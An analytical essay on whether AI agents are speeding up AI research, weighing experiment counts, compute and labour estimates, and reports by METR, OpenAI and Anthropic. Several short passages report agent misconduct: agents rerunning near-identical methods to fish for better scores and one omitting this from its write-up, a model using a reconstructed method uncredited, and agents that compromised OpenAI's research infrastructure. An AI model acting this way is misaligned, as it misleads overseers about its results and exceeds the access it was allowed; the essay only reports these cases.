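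Some of that money went to experiments that could not have taught the agents anything. When they got stuck, both agents repeatedly trained nearly identical versions of the same method and kept the best score. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average, which makes a useless method look better. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

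Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it, so they didn't have to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI gave a third model, Fable 5, the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

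Sol and Fable 5 didn't find a good idea with the compute they had, while Fable 5.1 had the idea but couldn't make it work. More experiments could help with Fable 5.1's problem if the agent used them to find the fault in its implementation.

The 15% figure compares Sol's result with SDPO, a published success, so it doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human research team. Many other teams have probably spent similar amounts of compute on ideas that failed. If the value of ideas has a fat tail, a typical human attempt would also fall far short of SDPO. The test covers only one method so far, though Epoch AI plans to expand it. Epoch AI also notes that current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

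### Equal budgets and unequal results

When agents get the same computing budget, differences in their results have to come from how they use it. *ResearchGym* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 (2025) three times on each of five research tasks, with one GPU for up to 24 hours per run. The agent beat the starting method in only one of the 15 runs. In that run it also beat the human solution, which came from a paper highlighted by a leading machine learning conference.

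The agent's performance usually levelled off after about nine hours. More compute can still help after that, but the GPU is probably better used to start again than to continue, since two nine-hour attempts take less time than one full run. If each attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of success, making two raises the chance of at least one success from 6.7% to 12.9%.

In a more recent test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, agents spend 24 hours on one H100 building a program that compresses a given dataset as much as possible. The compressed file must reproduce the original exactly, and its size includes the program needed to unpack it, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a lucky measurement. Vals AI uses NNCP, an existing neural-network compressor, as a reference point.

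| Model | Size of result compared with NNCP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6% larger | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.5% larger | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.4% larger | $113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.0% larger | $274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.6% larger | $113 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11.8% larger | $293 |

With the hours and the chip held fixed, the choice of model made a large difference, and spending predicted the result poorly. Fable 5.2 nearly matched NNCP, while Opus 5.5 cost slightly more and fell much further short of it. Gemini 4 Argon beat two models that cost more than twice as much.

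### People working with two different models

Evidence from agents working alone is incomplete, because researchers at AI companies also use them as assistants. METR argued in July 2026 that the best way to measure the benefit of this assistance would be to compare people working with and without AI, but that such an experiment is hard to organise.

Four months later, METR tried an easier comparison in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

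Random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers chose the better model, a problem in most comparisons of this kind. But METR calls the study a pilot, and the 1.8 figure is the advantage of one model over another. The gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller, depending on whether Opus 4.6 helped or hindered.

The 1.8 is also an estimate of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output with compute held fixed, on a task where researchers can test changes quickly. An AI company's overall progress would speed up by less, because its compute stays the same. In the version of the research production function that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, making every researcher 1.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.38.

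### From one task to a research programme

In all of these studies, people chose the task and decided how to score it. That makes the returns measurable, but it leaves out much of what a research team does. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this objection to benchmarks in which success is easy to verify. In two case studies from July 2026, agents worked on questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

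Very high experiment volume also depends on results that take little time and money to score. Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments in two days because each took minutes. METR points out that some work at AI companies can be tested this way, such as making finished models cheaper to run. But a developer may not know how much a new pretraining method benefits a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training. AI companies' own tests of AI research ability also tend to use little compute. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test involves improving a model using only CPUs, and OpenAI has used the NanoGPT speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day.

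These limits could make a research programme's returns lower than the measured ones, but the returns could also be higher, because an agent that has run out of improvements to one training script can move to a part of the system that nobody has tuned, such as the code that prepares training data. Even a large gain there may have little effect overall. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of code by 23%, but this reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

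## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies have records of their own experiments on far larger models than any of these tests used, and in the autumn of 2026 two companies gave outsiders a partial view of those records. OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers work that contain the most direct public evidence on experiment volume. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks, and METR's findings are the best public evidence on whether progress inside a leading company has sped up.

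### OpenAI's record number of experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase correlated with the spread of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

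Fortune (2026) described the record as experiments per researcher, which isn't quite the same measure. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and some of them may run no experiments. If an agent helps one of these people run a first experiment, the total rises, but the average per active experimenter may fall.

Agent use grew very quickly over the same months. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Agents were then working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the human staff.

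In January, researchers mostly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August they used agents more for everything, notably for technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These changes should let a person run more experiments, but they do little to help that person choose better ones.

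OpenAI set its record during an unusual month. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it further restricted work on its new Astra model because of evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the compute, and the total shrank by only about 2%.

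Experiments per person peaked in August, when OpenAI was using much less compute for experiments on its newest class of models. Some of the experiments on those models tested safety and security measures, and between 20 July and 6 August these tests took up most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted experiments, but a record count in August need not mean a record number of near-frontier experiments.

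OpenAI says its figures fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they do badly take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and compute may also matter more.

### The November follow-up

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). It sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and OpenAI ECI. OpenAI ECI is a capability index named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

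It is odd that OpenAI classifies experiments as an output, since a company runs them to find better methods. Under this classification, a company that doubled its experiments but learned nothing from the extra ones would have doubled an output. The capability index is closer to a true output, but it also rises when a company trains a larger model with the same methods. So if experiments and capability rose together, that wouldn't establish that the experiments caused the gain.

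The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives several of the November figures. By October, median agent use had reached $2,400 per researcher per day, and agents worked an average of 45.6 hours per researcher each day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

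In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, the agents had begun to suggest experiments as well as run them.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% of the team can do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. This gain is modest compared with the growth in agent use, although people may find it hard to imagine their team at 60% of its size.

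### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models.

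METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this judgement, mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
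|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At the low end of the estimate in the second row, there is almost no acceleration to explain. METR offers two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

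The estimate also depends on internal models that the public has never used. Their scores raise the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier. They also make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no change in pace before or after. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at released models could make that case.

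METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Mowshowitz summarises as having observed no strong diminishing returns. This is weaker evidence about returns to experiments than it sounds, because Anthropic's AI labour and compute were both growing extremely fast, so its progress could have accelerated even if ideas were getting much harder to find. The finding does count against a hard ceiling just above the present level of effort, of the kind that an elasticity of substitution (σ) near zero would produce if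 the supply of experiments stopped growing.

Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

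A disagreement about an earlier Anthropic document suggests how much room there was for judgement. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

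The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### From faster models to faster researchers

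*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling in the pace of capability gains to the larger speedup in algorithmic progress that it implies, and then to a still larger speedup in research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Capability depends on both training compute and methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of improvement a year. For total improvement to double from two units a year to four while training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much AI contributed to it.

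The second step estimates how much faster the people and agents who look for those methods must work. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so labour has an exponent of 0.5. If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the desired factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the required uplift might be about 10-fold, close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from using internal models.

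Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speedup in labour would make overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

The agreement with the staff's figure is only modestly reassuring, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Other indicators are lower or less specific. Kwa (2026), for example, infers from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges only that researcher uplift is above 2. Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift, the two exponents would add to 1, and an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough, ignoring the extra difficulty of later ideas. Whether the calculation implies that Anthropic's researchers have become three or nine times as productive therefore depends on how much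 extra compute they were given.

### Tadepalli's decomposition

On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that a large share of what METR attributed to AI was due to this extra compute. The argument starts from the version of the research production function with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so an extra chip is worth more to the company than before. In this function, the value of an extra unit of compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If compute costs the same as before, the company should keep adding it until that ratio is back at its old level, which happens when R&D compute has also grown by a factor of K. Then

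speed of progress = K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K

Measured in logarithms, so that the two factors add up, faster researchers account for 55% of the speedup and the additional compute for 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, which puts the share due to AI below half. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

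The split depends on the weights of compute and labour, but not on the Cobb-Douglas assumption about how easily one can be substituted for the other. If the price of compute is constant, the company restores the old ratio of compute to labour whatever σ is, and at that ratio each input has the same weight as before. With the elasticity of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill derived from spending at AI companies, AI's share would fall to about 26%. To produce METR's figure, labour would need a weight of about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with estimates that AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff.

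Tadepalli also draws on what METR published. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but R&D compute could still have grown faster. According to Barlark, the post quotes Anthropic researchers who say they now try many more experiments at once, and one who is limited by ideas and compute but no longer by writing code. These remarks are the closest the public discussion comes to evidence on Anthropic's experiment volume, and they suggest that volume and the pace of progress rose together. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that Anthropic can buy more.

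The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy additional chips while supply is tight or take them from training runs and paying customers, and Tadepalli concedes that each additional unit of compute probably costs more than the last. If so, the company adds less compute, and more of the credit goes back to AI. The next table shows how much, using the same exponents.

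| Rise in the cost of an extra unit each time R&D compute doubles | AI's share of the effect of AI and added compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

The post emphasises the last row. For AI's share of the combined effect to be 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, and Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment that would be best at constant prices. Tadepalli would be shocked if a company that constantly reconsiders how to divide its compute had adjusted so little. But the second row matters more for the claim that AI's share is below half, because a cost increase of only 15% per doubling would bring it back to half. A company that has to turn away customers to free up chips could easily face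 a steeper increase. If labour and compute are complements, as the researchers' remarks suggest, AI's share rises more slowly with cost. Barlark reports that it then stays under 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

The other weakness is that the extra compute is inferred from what a sensible company would do, though spending figures allow a rough check. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year until 2025 and has grown almost fivefold a year since, which puts it about a quarter above the earlier trend. If progress has doubled in speed, compute can account for 36% of the acceleration only if R&D compute is about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The smaller rise in total spending suggests that the shift towards compute was smaller than the simplest version of the argument assumes. It doesn't refute the argument, because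 R&D compute may have grown faster than the total and spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips.

### What counts as a cause

Part of this disagreement would remain even if Anthropic published everything. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company responds by doubling its R&D compute, so that progress doubles. Without the AI tools, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra compute and progress would have continued at its old pace, so by that standard AI caused the whole speedup. With the tools but no extra compute, progress would have been 1.46 times as fast, so by this second standard AI caused a little over half of the speedup and the compute caused the rest.

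The first comparison is useful for predicting what happens when AI systems improve further, as long as companies can keep buying compute, while the second is useful for predicting how a limit on compute would affect progress. Tadepalli addresses the second question and concludes that the result supports regulations that restrict R&D compute.

As Cotra describes Anthropic's threshold, capabilities must be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute that a company buys because its AI tools have made experiments more valuable could be attributed to either cause, so applying the threshold depends on how that compute is classified. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In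 its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What an estimate of returns would need

To estimate an AI company's returns to experiments, an outsider would need to know how many experiments it ran in a given period, how much compute they used and how much they improved its methods. No company appears to have published all three for the same period in a usable form.

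OpenAI comes closest, since its November report covers both experiments and capability. The inputs it lists are agent use, the cost of that use relative to labour, and how researchers spend their time. It doesn't list experiment compute, so readers can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of additional chips. They would also need to adjust the capability index for the compute used to train each model.

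Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, how much of their R&D is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. None of these measures counts experiments. The paper also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. By its measure, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

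Even complete records would be hard to interpret if everything in them rose smoothly together, as the inputs to AI research have for years, so interruptions are more informative. OpenAI's restrictions in July and August abruptly cut experiments on one class of model and moved most of the compute to others, for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Erdil and colleagues looked for this kind of outside change in the Stockfish record and couldn't find one. OpenAI published the change in compute, but not a matching measure of how fast its methods improved before and after. Its staff could attempt the analysis, though it would need care because the restrictions also disrupted researchers' work.

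METR had access to much of the equivalent data at Anthropic, including internal metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the training compute used for each. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations similar access and have them monitor measures such as its compute allocation.

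## How to read a rising experiment count

An experiment contributes to progress only if its result leads to a better method. OpenAI, which reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter for August 2026, describes such figures as fairly easy to measure but hard to interpret.

Some of the interpretation is simple arithmetic:

experiments completed = (chip-hours set aside for experiments · share of those hours in use) / chip-hours per experiment

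This formula has no term for researchers, so an agent that writes and launches experiments can raise the count only by keeping the chips busier, using fewer chip-hours per experiment, or giving the company a reason to buy more chips. If the count quadruples, at least one of these terms has changed, and the effect on progress depends on which.

### Why a count rises

The simplest cause of a rising experiment count is more compute. If compute quadruples and experiments stay as large and as informative as before, the same staff has to come up with four times as many ideas and interpret four times as many results. Progress speeds up, but by less than a factor of four.

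A developer can also run more experiments by using its existing chips more of the time. If the chips were idle half the time, agents that watch runs overnight and restart failed ones could at most double the experiment count. This increase helps progress as much as the same increase from buying more chips.

Faster training code cuts the chip-hours per run without making the test model smaller. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's models speed up a script that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the script about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A company has presumably tuned its main code far better than that script, but an afternoon's work on neglected code could quadruple the number of experiments. If the same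 speedup works in the largest training runs, it is itself progress. But a company that uses the saved compute to train a larger model can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

The count may also have risen because each run got smaller. A team that halves both the size of its test models and the amount of training data can run four times as many experiments on the same chips. It learns more only if results from the smaller models are nearly as good at predicting what will help a large one.

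Finally, the ideas being tested may have got weaker. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. When an experiment took a day to write, researchers tested only ideas that seemed worth a day. If an agent can write it in minutes, far more ideas seem worth testing. Suppose a team goes from 100 experiments a month to 400, and the additional 300 yield a fifth as much on average as the original 100. Progress is then 1.6 times as fast, but the average experiment yields 60% less. If the chips were already fully used, the weak experiments would delay stronger ones, and progress could slow down.

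The count also depends on what is recorded as one experiment. A researcher who tries 16 learning rates may consider that one experiment, while the software that schedules the jobs records 16.

### A fourfold rise, worked through

Suppose a developer reports four times as many experiments as a year ago, with the same number of researchers working at the same speed. If compute quadrupled and the runs stayed the same size, a compute exponent of 0.45 gives

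research effort = 4^0.45 = 1.87

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights on compute and labour, it is

research effort = 2 / (1/4 + 1) = 1.60

The table converts effort into progress using the exponents from the Stockfish record, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, for a developer whose methods would otherwise have improved threefold every year. The last two columns show how much higher A is than it would have been without the change.

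| What lies behind the fourfold count | Research effort | Speed of progress at first | A after one year | A in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the compute and four times the labour | 4.00 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 3.08 |
| Four times the compute, exponent 0.67 | 2.53 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Four times the compute, exponent 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Four times the compute, σ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
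| Smaller runs that together reveal no more than before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The speeds in the table may be too low. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 describes the speed of progress, so he would read the third row as a speedup of 1.87, with no further discount for λ. The Stockfish λ also measures the response to the number of tests, so it may already include the effect of a shortage of people with good ideas. Applying it after a compute exponent would then count that shortage twice. If λ is 1, the speed of progress equals the research effort in the second column. With a fixed staff, a fourfold rise in the experiment count could therefore mean anything from no speedup to a speedup of about 2.5.

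A team can do worse than the last row, because smaller runs can reduce its expected gain. If a team goes from 100 experiments to 400 that are each a quarter of the size, the correlation (ρ) between test results and true value may fall from its original level, say 0.8. When only the best idea counts and quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the original expected gain was 0.8 · 2.51, or 2.01 standard deviations. The best of 400 averages 2.97, so the team matches its old gain if ρ falls to about 0.68. If ρ falls to 0.6, the team gains 11% less than before, despite four times as many experiments.

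If the team can instead combine every idea that helps, the total gain is proportional to n · ρ, and the break-even point drops to 0.2. A team with many things to improve can therefore tolerate much less reliable tests than one looking for a single best optimizer. Both calculations assume that the additional ideas are as good as the old ones and that adopting a change takes no resources.

### What eight times as much code implies

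In July 2026, Kwa tried to draw a firmer conclusion from a different count. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Kwa assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else she does, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Let M be the factor by which her code output has grown and c the share of her time that she spent coding before AI tools. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if AI speeds up only the coding,

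researcher uplift = M^c

Kwa sets c at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83. If AI also made the rest of her work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes σ = 1, where σ now describes how easily coding can replace other research work. Nobody knows the true value of σ, but it hardly affects the answer.

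| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When coding and other research work are complements (low σ), extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so a researcher whose coding speeds up moves her time to other work. If she still produces eight times as much code in a third of the time, she must be coding about 23 times as fast. When they are substitutes (high σ), she spends nearly all her time coding and needs a much smaller speedup to reach the same output. Extra code keeps its value at high σ but soon loses it at low σ, which offsets the larger speedup there, so the resulting uplifts are almost the same.

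That they match so closely is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, moving σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

c · (1 − c) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output had grown a hundredfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.8 at σ = 0.5 and 26 at σ = 2.

The eightfold figure also rules out very low values of σ. If σ were 0, researchers would have no use for more code without a matching amount of other work, and code output could at most double. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies that σ is above 0.5.

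With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 gives the company an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, so its overall progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two.

### Objections to the inference

The most obvious objection is that AI systems write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. The central estimate, which Kwa calls sketchy, was 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. In one version of the model, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, and the corrected figure then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

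Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. The newest models don't seem much wordier than the ones just before them.

Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. The model allows for some of this, since additional code loses value when σ is low. Most people produce such code less than 25 times as fast as they could by hand, so if they choose sensibly how to spend their time, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much per unit of work as the code they would otherwise have written themselves.

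But researchers may not choose sensibly how to spend their time. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and company policy may encourage it. In METR's 2025 study, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. If researchers spend too much time on code, the time they spend is no longer a guide to the code's value.

The average may also mislead. Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few very heavy users of agents could account for much of the rise.

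After weighing these problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gives the problems more weight. He estimates that the true rise is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. If researchers spend half their time coding, that would mean an uplift of 1.6 and an R&D speedup of 1.3.

Other evidence on uplift is too imprecise to settle the disagreement. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this in the past. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees that month, the median estimate was a fourfold rise in output, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. A separate analysis by METR (2026)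 estimated how much faster seven of its staff completed tasks with an agent than they would have without one. The time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, but they apply only to tasks that people chose to give to an agent, and METR's *Notes* present the method as a way to find an upper bound.

### From code to experiments

Applying Kwa's formula to experiments also requires accounting for compute, because experiments need it, whereas code takes mostly researchers' time. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time preparing and running experiments and now complete four times as many. The formula gives an uplift of 2, and σ again matters little (2.1 at σ = 0.5 and 1.9 at σ = 2). With Greenblatt's exponents, that uplift makes progress 2.7 times as fast if compute also quadruples. If compute stayed the same and the runs shrank, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast, and slower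 still if the smaller runs were also less informative.

A rising experiment count also may not reflect a real productivity uplift, because researchers can launch more runs without doing more work. A researcher who changes one line of a script can test 40 settings instead of 10. Her count quadruples while her productivity stays the same, just as wordy code inflates a line count. Other objections to counting lines of code also apply to counting experiments. Some experiments are weak, just as some code is barely useful, and the average per experimenter changes when staff start running experiments for the first time.

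Experiments are better evidence than code in one respect: they use chips that colleagues also want, so a company has a reason to refuse pointless ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a company's spending on each input reflects its beliefs about what that input contributes, even if the company doesn't divide its budget perfectly. A company that quadruples its spending on experiments presumably believes the additional ones are worth the money. This reasoning applies to spending rather than to the number of experiments, because a company can run thousands of additional tiny experiments at hardly any cost.

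### From better methods to better models

Better methods matter because they lead to more capable models, which in turn can help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this loop as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage rise in one quantity from a 1% rise in the one before it:

- **From research effort to methods.** This is r, the returns to research. The paper sets it at 1, on the assumption that A and research effort have both been growing threefold a year.
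- **From methods to capability.** The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points.
- **From capability to research effort.** More capable models do more of the research. The paper found almost no evidence on the size of this effect.

If the product of the three is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips. With the paper's values for the first two, reaching that threshold would require each additional point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

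As a rough check, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff reported that researchers' productivity rose fourfold over that range, which would mean each point raised it by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the paper predicts that each point will have a larger effect as models improve.

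If a fourfold rise in the experiment count raises research effort by a factor of 1.60 to 1.87, and r is 1, the chain implies that A eventually rises by the same factor, which adds roughly three to four points to the index. For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If the count rose only because the runs shrank, the gain could be zero. These estimates leave out the feedback from better models to research and assume that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale.

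The paper also lists the data that researchers would need to estimate each link.

| Link | What outsiders have now | What companies could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to methods | Total headcounts and uncertain estimates of training compute since 2024 | Training compute of new models, staff by role and seniority, experiment compute by research area |
| Compute and labour within research effort | An inconclusive estimate based on relative prices | Results from teams with randomly assigned budgets |
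| Methods to capability | Estimates that assume the same gain at every scale | Efficiency measured at several scales |
| Capability to research effort | Surveys and benchmark scores | Compute used by AI agents for research, randomised trials of AI tools |

A cheaper alternative to assigning budgets at random would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would separate the effect of more researchers from that of more compute.

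Agents' compute use can affect experiment counts because agents and experiments can run on the same chips. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's total research compute could therefore grow faster than its experiment compute, and an outsider who knows only the total would overestimate the compute used for experiments.

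### What to publish alongside the count

If gains add up, progress over a month is

number of experiments · share adopted · average gain per adopted change

The count is only the first factor. The next table shows two hypothetical companies that started from the figures in the second column and now both report four times as many experiments. A run counts as large if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run.

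| | Before | Company X now | Company Y now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per month | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
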